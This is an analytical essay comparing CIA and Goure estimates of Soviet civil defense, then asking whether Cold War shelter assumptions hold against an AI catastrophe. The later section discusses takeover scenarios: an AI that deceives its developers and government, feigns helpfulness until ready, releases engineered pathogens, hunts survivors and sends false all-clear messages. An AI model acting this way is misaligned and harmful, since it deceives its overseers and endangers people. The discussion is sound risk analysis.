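The Soviet government trained the whole population in civil defense. The CIA's *Civil Defense in the Soviet Union* (1969) reported six compulsory courses since 1955, and civil defense was also a required school subject. About 10 million people a year received some 20 hours of instruction, according to the CIA's *Comparison of US and USSR Civil Defense Programs* (1969).

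Soviet planners expected most people to spend three to five days in a shelter, not two weeks, and then move into undamaged buildings or leave the area. Many shelters in apartment houses held no food, so residents were to bring enough for three days. This was too little for heavy fallout. Radiation of 1,000 roentgens per hour one hour after an explosion is still about 63 roentgens per hour at ten hours. A Soviet manual that Goure cites prescribed more than five days in a shelter wherever the level at ten hours was above 25, followed by more than 15 days indoors. Goure conceded that people in such areas might have to come out early to look for food and water.

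### What a week of warning was worth

In July 1978 the CIA released an unclassified study of the program. According to the Office of Technology Assessment's summary of the study, the Soviet Union probably had blast shelters for virtually all of its leaders, about 110,000 people. Shelters at key economic sites could hold 12 to 24 percent of the workforce. At least 10 to 20 percent of city dwellers, including essential workers, had a place in a blast shelter. The workforce figure was less reliable than it looked. The National Security Council's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* attributes it to a single sample of industrial sites.

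Everyone else depended on evacuation. The CIA thought most people could leave the cities in two or three days, and that the largest cities might need a week. Samuel Huntington, a political scientist on the National Security Council staff, had already passed on the classified estimates to the White House. Huntington (1977), in *Principal Findings and Political Implications of Interagency Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, gives these results for an American attack on economic targets with 2,200 weapons:

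| Time to prepare | Deaths | Deaths and injuries |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 hours | 50–70 million | 120 million |
| Less than 24 hours | Over 50 million | Over 100 million |
| 2–3 days | 15–20 million | 50 million |
| Over 7 days | 5–10 million | 20 million |

Most of the gain came between the first and third days, when people would be leaving the cities. Boeing, which also built American nuclear missiles, calculated that people who walked for a day would spread over a circle about 30 miles in radius. The residents of a city of one million would then average about 350 people per square mile. A one-megaton air burst produces at least 5 psi over about 61 square miles, so it would expose about 21,500 of them to that pressure.

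The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency was much less optimistic. The Office of Technology Assessment reports both sets of estimates, and the table converts them using the Soviet population of about 257 million.

| Assumption | Source | Deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| People walk out for a day and don't dig shelters | Boeing | 69 million | 27% |
| People walk out for a day and dig shelters | Boeing | 10 million | 4% |
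| Full evacuation without fallout protection | Boeing | 21 million | 8% |
| Full evacuation with hasty shelters | Boeing | 5 million | 2% |
| Evacuation | Arms control agency | 25–35 million | 10–14% |
| Evacuation, with the United States targeting evacuees | Arms control agency | About 50 million | 19% |
| The same, using reserve weapons and ground bursts | Arms control agency | 70–85 million | 27–33% |

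Much of the disagreement was over whether evacuees could dig adequate shelters. Boeing calculated that shelters would save almost 60 million of the people who had walked out of the cities. In tests, American families built adequate ones in 24 to 36 hours, but they had tools and instructions. The arms control agency assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection from fallout. That seems the safer assumption for a Russian winter, when the ground is frozen.

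The analysts also disagreed about what the United States would aim at. Evacuation would save tens of millions of people if the United States wanted to destroy factories, but it could target the evacuees in the countryside if it wanted to kill as many people as possible.

Soviet leaders would also have had to order the evacuation in time. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, they might not have done so because emptying the cities could provoke an American attack or leave people exposed on the roads during one, and because a long evacuation would disrupt the economy. The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1986) suggested that they could begin evacuating quietly, for example by sending children away as if to summer camp.

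### How each side counted shelter places

Goure arrived at a far higher number of shelter places than the CIA. He interviewed 27 people who had recently left the Soviet Union, eight of whom had worked on the design, construction or inspection of shelters. Between them they knew of shelters in 21 cities. Using their accounts and Soviet publications, he assumed what share of each group had a place and multiplied it by official population and employment figures:

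| Group | Assumed share with a place | Places |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial workers | 50–70% | 17–23.8 million |
| Pupils and students | 50–100% | 18.8–30.4 million |
| Other workers and officials | Mostly 20–70% | 9.2 million |
| City dwellers at home, in subways and in other public places | 25% | 39 million |
| Total | | 84–102.4 million |

The total came to shelter places for between 53 and 64 percent of the urban population. Goure called the shares "admittedly impressionistic". More than two-thirds of the places were in schools, colleges, homes and public spaces, for which he had the least evidence. He also counted places rather than people, and a worker might have one place at the factory and another at home but could use only one at a time. Some of the basements lacked ventilation equipment, so people could stay in them for only four to six hours after closing the doors.

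The CIA relied more on shelters its analysts could identify, so it risked missing some. In a 1976 memorandum, it acknowledged "major gaps" in its knowledge. In March 1977, officials reviewing a draft for publication objected to shelter statistics that analysts had extrapolated from fragmentary data, according to Murphy (1977), in *Release of 'The Soviet Civil Defense Program' as Unclassified*. The officials proposed removing most of these statistics.

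Even so, the CIA had good reason to doubt Goure's figure for homes. In 1969 it had noted that the Soviet Union was building many apartment blocks and industrial buildings without basements.

Later estimates were also closer to the lower count. In 1977 the intelligence agencies expected shelters for 15 to 30 percent of city dwellers by 1985. The 1986 memorandum put the figure for 1984 at 11.2 percent, about a fifth of Goure's estimate. Cities of more than a million people could shelter 16.9 percent of their residents, while those with fewer than 100,000 could shelter 8.4 percent. This difference may explain part of Goure's error, if his interviewees came mainly from large cities. Using every subway tunnel and station would have added at most 3.6 million places.

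But the 1986 figure came from the same agencies as the earlier ones, so it does not independently confirm them. It does suggest that the Soviet Union was not about to complete its shelters. Some of Goure's interviewees had expected completion within about three years, while the CIA forecast only 11.5 percent by 1994.

### Rubles and dollars

The cost estimates were even harder to compare, because each covered something different:

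| Estimate | What it covers | Rubles | Dollars, if duplicated in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1976 costs | Civil defense program | 400 million a year | $2 billion a year |
| Goure, 1978 | Shelter construction alone | 2 billion a year | Not given |
| CIA, 1983 | Relocation sites for leaders since the 1950s | 8–16 billion in total | $28–56 billion in total |
| CIA, 1984 costs | Staff, military units and their facilities, urban blast shelters | 470 million a year | $4.5 billion a year |

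The $2 billion estimate drew the most attention because the United States was spending about $220 million a year on civil defense, including state and local money. But it was the cost of copying the Soviet program at American wages, and Soviet conscripts and officials cost far less. About three-quarters of the estimate was for personnel, or about $12,800 for each of the program's 117,000 full-time staff, which was an ordinary American salary at the time.

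The CIA had explained the problem in 1969, using the training program as an example. Soviet citizens had to attend without pay, so the courses cost only about 100 million rubles a year. An American program that paid its trainees could have cost $1.2 billion. The dollar figure was a fair measure of how much labor the Soviet Union was devoting to civil defense, but a poor measure of how much it was sacrificing or how many shelters it was building.

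Goure's estimate had a different weakness, in that any error in his number of shelter places produced a proportional error in the cost. He multiplied 84 million to 102 million places by 500 rubles each and spread the total over 20 years, which gave 2.1 billion to 2.5 billion rubles a year. He acknowledged that older shelters might have cost only 250 rubles a place, which would halve the result, but he settled on about 2 billion because underground factories and bunkers for the elite would add to the cost.

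Goure's total required building more than 4 million shelter places a year. The CIA's 1986 figures imply much slower construction. Even if all 470 million rubles had gone to shelters at 500 rubles a place, they would have paid for only 940,000 places a year, and the money also had to cover staff and military units.

The dollar estimates also made the program appear to grow faster than it did. From 1976 to 1984, the estimated cost rose by about 18 percent in rubles but more than doubled in dollars. American inflation alone would have raised $2 billion in 1976 to about $3.7 billion in 1984.

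### Why the same evidence served both sides

Huntington predicted that "both the alarmists and the relaxers" would find support in the 1977 study. The intelligence agencies had already disagreed about the 1976 memorandum. The State Department's analysts considered the program a prudent precaution against attack by a nuclear-armed enemy, and did not expect it to make Soviet leaders more willing to risk war. The intelligence chiefs of the Army, Navy and Air Force accepted the same facts but saw the program as part of an effort to fight and survive a nuclear war. They expected the Soviet Union to use the resulting advantage to put pressure on other countries.

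The large size of the Soviet civil defense organization could mean that Soviet leaders were serious about surviving a war, or that a bureaucracy had kept growing because nobody stopped it. Some of its apparent growth also came from Americans learning more about it. The American estimate of its full-time staff rose from at least 50,000 in November 1976 to 117,000 in October 1977, and the organization can hardly have doubled in 11 months.

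Manuals and exercise reports were just as ambiguous. Skeptics quoted by the Office of Technology Assessment complained that others treated guesses about a plan as proof that it existed, then assumed it would work because it existed. The CIA's 1978 study mentioned bureaucratic problems and public apathy. In 1986 the agency reported that many citizens ignored the lectures and treated exercises as a chance to socialize, though it still expected most of them to obey orders in a crisis. In 1969 the CIA thought the Soviet government valued training partly as a way to instill patriotism and discipline.

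Analysts drew opposite conclusions even from the Soviet choice between shelters and evacuation. Some in the West took the reliance on evacuation as a sign that the Soviet Union was not planning a surprise attack, because emptying its cities would alert the United States. Goure replied that the emphasis had moved to shelters, which would let Soviet leaders strike without that warning. His argument required the Soviet Union to have enough shelters, but by the later estimates nearly nine in ten city dwellers had none.

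The superpowers were negotiating limits on nuclear weapons at the time, so the numbers had political consequences. The CIA's *Unclassified Study of Soviet Civil Defense*, an internal memo from January 1978, warned that newspapers might focus on "2 billion dollars annually and 20 million casualties" and ignore the qualifications. Its author leaned against publishing the study, partly because people might think the agency was trying to influence the talks and the defense budget. The study came out six months later anyway.

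The officials who feared a Soviet plan to win a war were right that Americans had underestimated the program. But the program could encourage aggression only if Soviet leaders trusted it, and according to the 1977 study, they could not be confident of its protection. They would have known the condition of their shelters better than the CIA did. They also expected an attack to wreck their industry, whatever happened to the population.

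### The leadership bunkers

The strongest case for taking the program seriously concerned the country's leadership. The CIA's *Soviet Wartime Management* (1983) estimated that 179,000 officials would be responsible for keeping the country running in a nuclear war. Most of the increase from the earlier figure of 110,000 may reflect a change in definition, because the new figure included 60,000 full-time civil defense staff.

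The analysts calculated that these officials needed between 821 and 1,642 relocation sites from the national level down to the provinces, depending on whether each body had one site or two. The sites the analysts had found would have cost at least 1.5 billion rubles. From these they extrapolated a cost of 8 billion to 16 billion rubles for the whole country, so the located sites made up about a tenth to a fifth of the estimate.

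Most of the bunkers would not have survived if the United States had found and attacked them, so they relied on concealment, as the Greenbrier did. The exceptions were deep complexes at Sharapovo and Chekhov, near Moscow, for the country's top command. A reassessment had just found that these were deeper and harder than analysts had thought. In 1986 the CIA also described an enormous system of deep shelters under Moscow itself, connected by public and special subway lines.

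These bunkers improved the leaders' chances of surviving but could not guarantee that much of the country would survive with them. The CIA estimated in 1986 that an American retaliatory attack would cause at least 162 million casualties if the Soviets had little or no civil defense. Full sheltering and evacuation would reduce that to at least 30 million, but would require moving some 92 million people out of as many as 331 cities.

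### After Chernobyl and the Soviet collapse

Two months after the 1986 memorandum, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl. About 36 hours later, officials began to evacuate Pripyat, the town beside the plant. Some 1,200 buses took nearly 50,000 people out in about three hours. The authorities could move a town quickly once they decided to, with intact roads and a large city nearby to send buses. But in a nuclear war, taking a day and a half to decide could have led to millions of deaths.

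No complete Soviet shelter inventory appears to have become public since 1991, so the dispute over numbers remains unresolved. Many shelters in Russia and Ukraine became storerooms, garages or shops, and others flooded or lost their equipment. In 2006 the Russian government sold a command post 65 meters under central Moscow, which is now a museum.

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, people used some of the surviving shelters for protection against conventional weapons. Thousands moved into subway stations in Kyiv and Kharkiv. Some lived in the Kharkiv subway for about three months, until trains started running again. The city later opened classrooms in several stations.

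At the Azovstal steelworks in Mariupol, civilians and soldiers took refuge in Soviet-era shelters of the kind Goure's interviewees had described. Some civilians stayed for about two months, far longer than the three to five days in the Soviet plans. Many shelters withstood heavy bombing, but the people inside ran short of food, water and medicine. The last civilians left in early May 2022 under an agreement that the United Nations and the Red Cross helped arrange, and the soldiers surrendered later that month.

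In Ukraine, official lists overstated how many shelters people could use. On June 1, 2023, a missile attack on Kyiv killed three people outside a clinic whose shelter was locked. The government then inspected about 63,000 shelters, many of them ordinary basements, and found nearly a quarter locked or unfit for use.

Russia has also had to add shelters. In Belgorod, near the Ukrainian border, residents may have only seconds to take cover from shelling, so the authorities have placed small concrete shelters in the streets and at bus stops. In November 2024, Russia announced that it had begun producing a mobile shelter, the KUB-M, meant to protect 54 people from blast and fallout for 48 hours. Belgorod would need about 6,300 of them to hold all of its roughly 340,000 residents.

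## Shelters against an AI catastrophe: which Cold War assumptions hold

Cold War planners built shelters to save a government, a military command or as many citizens as possible. Since 2007 a few researchers have studied what they call refuges, which are shelters designed to keep a group alive through a global catastrophe so that civilization can recover. Most of this research concerns pandemics, asteroids and nuclear war. Most researchers who mention artificial intelligence conclude that a refuge would be useless against it. Whether they are right depends on what the AI does after the initial attack.

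### A place for a hundred people

In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, Hanson (2007) assumed that humanity could recover from about 100 survivors living close together. Groups of about 70 people seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. The survivors would probably start again as hunter-gatherers, so he suggested filling a refuge with people who already live that way. He thought their descendants could return to today's population and productivity within 20,000 years.

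A refuge is useful only if some people are much harder to kill than others. Hanson expressed this with a formula for the number of deaths, D:

1/D = 1/S + 1/T

The number of survivors is T²/(S + T), where T is the world's population and S is the disaster's severity, measured as the number of people it would kill if the population were unlimited. A disaster with S equal to T kills half the population, but it would kill everybody if everyone were equally vulnerable. In a world of 8 billion people, S would have to be about 80 million times T to leave only 100 alive.

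Extrapolating from past wars, Hanson put the chance of extinction at roughly one in a thousand a year if everyone is equally vulnerable. If vulnerability varies as in the formula, the chance of a disaster that leaves fewer than 100 people alive is one in 500,000 a year. He called the analysis crude, and no past war comes close to the scale of the disasters he applied it to. The logic still matters for AI because a refuge makes a few people much harder to kill than the rest. But an adversary that looks for survivors would concentrate on those people.

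Hanson thought the bunkers governments had built for nuclear war were similar to refuges and might be adaptable. In a 2007 article quoted in Beckstead's *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?* (2015), Jason Matheny knew of no refuge that was self-sufficient, remote and permanently occupied. Jebari wrote in *Existential Risks* (2014) that Cold War shelters could not protect humanity from extinction and had not been built to do so.

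Jebari proposed an underground refuge for about 150 people, mostly aged 18 to 40. The state would draft them at random, as it drafts jurors, quarantine them for a few weeks and replace them every year or so. The refuge would have a nuclear reactor, indoor farms and provisions for decades. Based on the cost of a missile submarine, he estimated that it would cost $2 billion, or perhaps ten times that. Even the lower figure is about $13 million per person, roughly a hundred times the cost of a bed at the Greenbrier.

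*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) sets the most demanding standard, surface independence. Such a refuge would need nothing from the Earth's surface and could be underground, underwater or in space. The paper also calls for it to be secret, continuously occupied and able to monitor the outside world so that the residents would know when to leave.

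### Beckstead's objection and the replies

Beckstead, then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that building a refuge helps only if a catastrophe happens, the people in the refuge survive it, and they can help civilization recover when the people outside could not do so alone.

He found very few catastrophes that fit. Some, which he called overkill, would destroy the refuge too. He put runaway AI in this group, along with alien invasion, because such powerful hostile forces "would probably have little trouble destroying any survivors." Others, such as earthquakes, would leave so many people alive that a refuge would hardly matter. Only an engineered pandemic or a bomb designed to spread long-lasting radioactive cobalt might leave a refuge's residents as the sole survivors, and he doubted that either would. A pandemic would also have to reach submarine crews and more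 than 100 largely uncontacted peoples.

If even one person in 10,000 survived outside, there would be 800,000 survivors, and a refuge of 150 would add almost nothing to their numbers, food or skills. Beckstead thought it might still add isolation and coordination, because its residents would be together and organized while other survivors were scattered. The charity evaluator GiveWell had paid for his earlier review of the subject and found it persuasive. Open Philanthropy's *Improving Disaster Shelters to Increase the Chances of Recovery* (2014) concluded that research on other approaches was probably more promising.

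In *Aquatic refuges for surviving a global catastrophe*, Turchin and Green replied that Beckstead had underestimated new technology, especially the danger of several engineered diseases released at once. They also thought an organized crew with supplies could speed up recovery even when many others survived. According to *Islands as refuges for surviving global catastrophes*, Jebari made a similar point at a 2017 workshop, saying that refuges could preserve culture and give scattered survivors a place to gather.

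Evidence from the coronavirus pandemic suggests that a refuge need not be a bunker. The Society for Risk Analysis's *How Will Humans Survive a Global Catastrophe?* (2022) describes a study by Seth Baum and Vanessa Adams, who found that China and Western Australia were both successful refuges during the pandemic's first two years. But each was a working society with millions of people, and the coronavirus killed only a small share of those it infected.

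None of these replies answers the objection about AI. Turchin and Green agreed with Beckstead that a malicious superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would always be overkill. A 2022 proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers, gave a more optimistic view of refuges in general, but the benefit it claimed was for risks from "non-agentic sources", meaning dangers that do not pursue goals.

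### A single blow or a takeover

Beckstead's category of runaway AI leaves out catastrophes in which AI causes the harm but does not go on to pursue the survivors. An AI system might help someone design a pathogen, or feed a false warning into a missile crisis. For someone in a shelter, the resulting pandemic or war would resemble one that people had started without AI.

Some people in the AI industry have talked about building shelters. Holistic News' *Are They Warning Us, or Selling Fear?* retells a Business Insider story about an AI researcher, given the pseudonym Henry, who wants a shelter with air filters and three years of food because he fears pathogens made by AI or with its help. Fortune (2025) reports that in 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told colleagues they would build a bunker before releasing artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system about as capable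 as a person at most mental work. The bunker was meant to protect AGI's scientists from other people, because he expected governments to covet the technology, according to the book behind the report.

In a takeover, the AI is a persistent adversary, meaning that it stays active after the first attack and can look for survivors, wait or strike again. In AI 2027, a scenario published in 2025 by a group of forecasters, an AI secretly infects almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030 and then triggers them. Drones kill the few survivors, including people in bunkers and sailors on submarines. *My response to AI 2027* (2025), an essay by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, quotes the passage.

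The table tests the main assumptions behind Cold War shelters against each kind of catastrophe.

| Cold War assumption | Single blow | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| The danger fades | Yes for fallout, usually for disease | No, and it may grow |
| Warning comes | Possibly before a war, perhaps not before a pandemic | Probably not in a form that people would act on |
| The location stays secret or does not matter | Mostly holds | Fails if searching is cheap |
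| Outside links can be restored | Holds, given time | Links may work but carry false messages |
| Stocks outlast the danger | Holds if they cover months or a few years | No known amount is enough |
| A legitimate authority emerges | Likely if many people survive | Real officials may be acting on the adversary's advice |
| A recoverable world remains | Mostly holds | Holds only if the adversary leaves room for people |

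### A danger that does not decay

Fallout weakens so quickly that the total dose has a limit. Suppose the radiation is 1,000 roentgens per hour one hour after an explosion. By the standard decay formula, someone who stayed outdoors from then on would receive no more than 5,000 roentgens, no matter how long they stayed, and more than two-thirds of that would come in the first two weeks.

A pathogen released only once would usually fade too, because it runs out of people to infect, but no general formula predicts how long that would take. Some germs survive in animals or soil, and anthrax spores from British weapons tests kept the Scottish island of Gruinard closed for 48 years. People in a shelter would need to test the outside air, water or animals, and a test for a new disease might not exist.

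There is no reason to expect a persistent adversary to weaken predictably over time. In the AI 2027 passage, the AI spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels before it attacks. If it kept building afterward, the danger to a shelter would grow as its supplies ran down. A shelter too well protected to be worth attacking in the first month might be worth attacking by the tenth year.

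### Warning and the decision to close the doors

If AI started a nuclear war, the warning would be much the same as in the Cold War, perhaps days of rising tension or only fifteen minutes. A silent pandemic could give no warning, because the people running for the shelter might already be infected by the time anyone fell ill. This is why Jebari wanted a refuge that was always occupied. It would work without warning, provided that it quarantined new arrivals for longer than the disease can stay hidden.

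It would help less in a takeover, because the residents would still have to know when to seal the doors. Jebari suggested an automatic temporary lock, triggered by a signal such as a dramatic fall in world stock prices. In AI 2027, however, the stock market is in a historic boom shortly before the first AI that schemes against its developers appears. Officials in the scenario consider a rogue AI possible but unlikely. They agree on an emergency shutdown system for data centers, but nobody is sure how to stop an AI from escaping and allying with a foreign power.

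One scenario cannot show that a takeover would come without warning, since a clumsy early attempt might alert everyone. But Soviet bombers would unavoidably appear on radar, whereas an AI that wanted to take over would have a motive to look helpful until it was ready. People might then have months of ambiguous evidence and never agree that it was time to close the shelter doors.

### Secret locations and cheap searches

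Hanson, Jebari, and Baum and colleagues all wanted refuges to be hard to find, mainly because desperate people might loot them or bring in disease. The Cold War record is fairly encouraging here. Neighbors of the Greenbrier bunker suspected its purpose for decades without learning the details, and a looter on foot could not search a whole state.

A shelter's location would have to be kept secret much more reliably in an AI takeover than during the Cold War, since the adversary would need to learn it only once and could take years to do so. Builders leave evidence in purchases, transport and workers' memories, as they did at the Greenbrier and at Canada's Diefenbunker. The Soviet Union would have needed spies and luck to piece this evidence together, while an AI with access to most of the world's records could do it far more quickly.

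Switzerland relied on having many shelters, about 370,000, so it could publish their locations. A shelter with about 24 places is not worth a nuclear warhead, but it might be worth attacking with a cheaper weapon. If 1,000 machines could each reach and open one shelter a day, they would open them all in about a year. Dispersal would still force the adversary to use time and machines, but each shelter would no longer be too small to be worth attacking.

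Moving helps protect submarines, as it did Cold War command aircraft. But submarines need food and maintenance, and Turchin and Green estimate that today's would last about five years at most without an overhaul in port.

### Messages, orders and the all-clear

After a nuclear war, a shelter's crew might have to repair an antenna before learning what was left of the country. After a pandemic, much of the equipment would be intact, but the people who ran it might be dead. In both cases, contact with the outside would be good news.

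During a takeover, a working radio could be more dangerous to a shelter's residents than a broken one, because the adversary might imitate a surviving government or send a false all-clear. False reports caused trouble for officials on September 11 even though no enemy had planted them. Baum and colleagues require residents to monitor the outside world and also to stay isolated from it. These requirements would conflict in a takeover, because the only evidence about when to leave would come through channels the adversary might control.

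Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, responded to Buterin's essay in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). In the discussion there, Thane Ruthenis argued that people could never make a reliable bargain with a superintelligence, because any tool it gave them to check its promises would contain a hidden flaw. The same reasoning applies to an AI's offer of safety to people in a shelter. It is less convincing if the AI is only somewhat more capable than its human opponents, because they might find the flaw.

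To preserve government authority, Cold War planners prepared lists of successors and draft orders, which would still be useful after a single attack. But Kokotajlo describes a situation in which the first superintelligence is deceiving both the company that built it and the US government, and both trust it. A shelter could then receive a genuine order from a legitimate president to open its doors, and obeying it could help the AI.

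Residents of a refuge would therefore need rules for refusing orders that sound lawful. Continuity planners never wanted anyone to have such rules. Jebari suggested that opening the doors might require a majority vote of the residents. A vote would slow down a frightened individual, but it would not help if everyone had heard the same false broadcast.

### What would be left outside

Most things that people have built would survive a pandemic, including the houses, farms, streets, mines and grain elevators that Beckstead listed. Recovery might still be slow. Jebari feared that survivors would struggle to restart industry because earlier generations have used up the most accessible coal and oil, so he wanted the refuge to hold solar cells and tools for making new equipment. Hanson thought depleted resources would probably matter little, and that on a cosmic scale it hardly mattered whether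 recovery took one thousand years or a hundred thousand.

Both views assume that the survivors would have land to recover on. An AI that had covered the prairies with factories might have no reason to give the land back, even if it never attacked the shelter. The residents would then have to stay underground or live outside on whatever terms the AI allowed. The Cold War offers no good comparison, because in its planners' worst cases the survivors of either superpower would still have been living among people.

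### From two weeks to an open-ended siege

Supplies grow in direct proportion to the length of the stay:

M = m × n × t

Here m is the weight of supplies each person uses per day, n is the number of people and t is the number of days. Turchin and Green allow 5 kilograms a day for food, medicine, clothing and spare parts, including the 1.7 kilograms that astronauts' rations would weigh. The table applies their figure to a refuge of 150 people. For comparison, it also gives the radiation outdoors at the end of each stay, starting from 1,000 roentgens per hour. The last column assumes, for illustration, that a persistent adversary has a constant 5 percent chance of finding the shelter each month.

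| Length of stay | Supplies | Outdoor radiation at the end | Chance that the adversary has not found the shelter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, as in a public fallout shelter | 10.5 tonnes | 0.9 roentgens per hour | 98% |
| 30 days, as in a command post | 22.5 tonnes | 0.4 | 95% |
| Six months, the largest published figure for the Greenbrier's food | 137 tonnes | 0.04 | 74% |
| Five years, as in a converted submarine | 1,370 tonnes | Below 0.003 | 5% |
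| Open-ended siege | Another 274 tonnes every year | Negligible | Approaches zero |

After a nuclear war, each extra month in a shelter makes it safer to leave. Under the last column's assumption, each extra month makes discovery more likely without making it any safer to leave. The actual monthly risk of discovery might not be constant. It would fall if the adversary lost interest or searched each area only once, and rise if the adversary kept adding machines, but the people inside would not know whether it was rising or falling.

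They could not learn much from silence, either. Suppose they begin with even odds that the adversary has gone, and that an adversary which is still there has a 90 percent chance of leaving no sign in any given year. After n silent years, the chance that it has gone is

P = 1/(1 + 0.9^n)

One year of silence raises the chance that the adversary is gone from 50 percent to only 53 percent, and after ten years it is still only 74 percent. With fallout, residents can use a radiation meter to check within seconds whether the danger has passed.

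For the first few years, machinery is a harder problem than the weight of supplies. An American Ohio-class submarine carries 24 missiles of 59 tonnes each, and Turchin and Green calculate that the same weight of supplies would last its crew of 155 for five years. Henry's three years of food would weigh about 1.9 tonnes per person at the astronauts' ration. But a submarine can run for only a limited time without an overhaul, and submarines usually remove carbon dioxide with chemicals that the crew cannot renew.

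To hold out longer, residents would have to produce food, which takes a lot of energy. A person's diet supplies about 100 watts on average. If lamps and plants together turn 1 percent of the electricity into food energy, a rough figure for indoor farming, each person needs about 10 kilowatts and a refuge of 150 needs 1.5 megawatts. A reactor that generates this much electricity releases about 4.5 megawatts of heat in all, about 300 times the residents' body heat.

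Baum and colleagues suggest sending that heat into rock, groundwater or ice, so a refuge that needed nothing from the surface could still depend on the ground around it for cooling. Cooling is harder at depth because rock warms by about 25°C per kilometer. At 3,500 feet, the depth planned for the bunker under Washington, the rock would be about 27°C warmer than near the surface. Baum and colleagues also note that making food chemically would take less energy than growing plants, though people might not enjoy eating it.

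Permanent occupation would prevent the neglect that ruined the American public shelters. Residents who ate the stored food every day would notice if it went bad, and staff who relied on the air system would repair it. Living there permanently would also provide longer and more useful trials than the Cold War experiments, none of which lasted more than two weeks. Jebari wanted researchers to study each year's residents, and Hanson suggested isolating people near a refuge to see whether they could return to a simple life.

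This partly answers *The Bunker Fallacy*, a 2024 critique on the Effective Altruism Forum, which objects that only a planetary catastrophe can test a bunker. Builders can test the air, food, machinery and some of the social life in advance. They cannot rehearse being hunted by a persistent adversary, or how people would behave once they believed that nobody outside was left, because volunteers in a year-long trial expect to go home when it ends.

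### When no shelter is enough

Some recent writers reject the idea of sheltering from AI. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous author on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that billionaires' bunkers would fail against an AGI, which would eliminate humanity with "absolute certainty" if it judged people an obstacle. The warning is sensible for someone who thinks money can buy safety, but the certainty is unjustified because the AI might be unable or unwilling to kill everyone.

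Krueger (2026), who runs Evitable, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, makes a better argument in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority*. He holds that all other work on resilience is meaningless if humanity dies out. A refuge is meant to prevent extinction, but the criticism still applies if the refuge would probably fail and the money could have gone to preventing the catastrophe. Turchin and Green, who favor submarine refuges, also call refuges "Plan B".

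### Adversaries that a shelter might outlast

A shelter has its best chance against an adversary with limited capabilities. Turchin and Green imagine a computer virus with some elements of AI that turns cars, household robots and military drones against people. The attack would die down as the machines ran out of energy and nobody built new ones. People in a submarine in deep water could wait that long, and people in a bunker with a few months of supplies might too. The most important Cold War assumption, that the danger fades, would hold in this case, though nobody could calculate in advance how long that would take.

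An AI confined to networks might shut down electricity, banking and water pumps but control few machines able to break down a door. A shelter with its own power and hand-operated valves would work well in this emergency, and many Cold War bunkers had both. Modern American continuity plans are less suitable, because officials spread among several cities would depend on communications that the AI might control. The AI could also pay or deceive people to get them to act for it, so its reach would not stay limited to networks forever.

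An indifferent AI might leave people alone because killing them was not worth the trouble. *How to survive in an AGI cataclysm*, an online discussion, lists this as one way someone might live through a takeover, but adds that such people could still die later as the environment deteriorated. One participant replies that being harmless is not enough, since people kill many ants that pose no threat to them. On this view, survivors would have to be useful, or take more resources to kill than they used. A group of 150 uses very little, so the AI would gain less by killing it. But if the AI wanted the land above the shelter, it might destroy the shelter without looking for it.

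The adversary might also lose. Buterin argued that a biological attack was far from certain to kill everyone, especially if other people had powerful AI too. He reasoned that if one AI could turn fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest could fill buildings with sensors, filters and germ-killing lamps. He saw "value in meeting a bar much lower than clean victory for humans." In such a war, a shelter would only have to last until the defenders won and could send the people inside a message they could trust.

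Kokotajlo conceded that a real conflict would probably be messier than AI 2027 suggests, but he still feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, another participant, thought a six-month gap might be tolerable because physical infrastructure takes years to build, which would slow the attacker too. Abram Demski doubted that the defenses would exist at all. He argued that if all the best AIs belonged to one hostile coalition, they could fail to invent whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version.

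Demski's objection is strong for defenses that people have yet to invent, but weaker for concrete, air filters and stored food, which people already know how to make without help. These cannot win the war, but they could keep some people alive while others fight it.

A version of Beckstead's argument applies here too, because an adversary too weak to reach a shelter may also be too weak to kill everyone outside. A refuge would save humanity from extinction only if the adversary could reach nearly everyone on the surface but not 150 people behind a sealed door. The most plausible case is an AI that released a pathogen and was then defeated, or lacked the machines to follow up the attack. The shelter would then need to be sealed with people already inside when the infection began, as in Jebari's design. If the occupants moved in only once an emergency began, as the Greenbrier's were meant to,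 they might bring the disease in with them.
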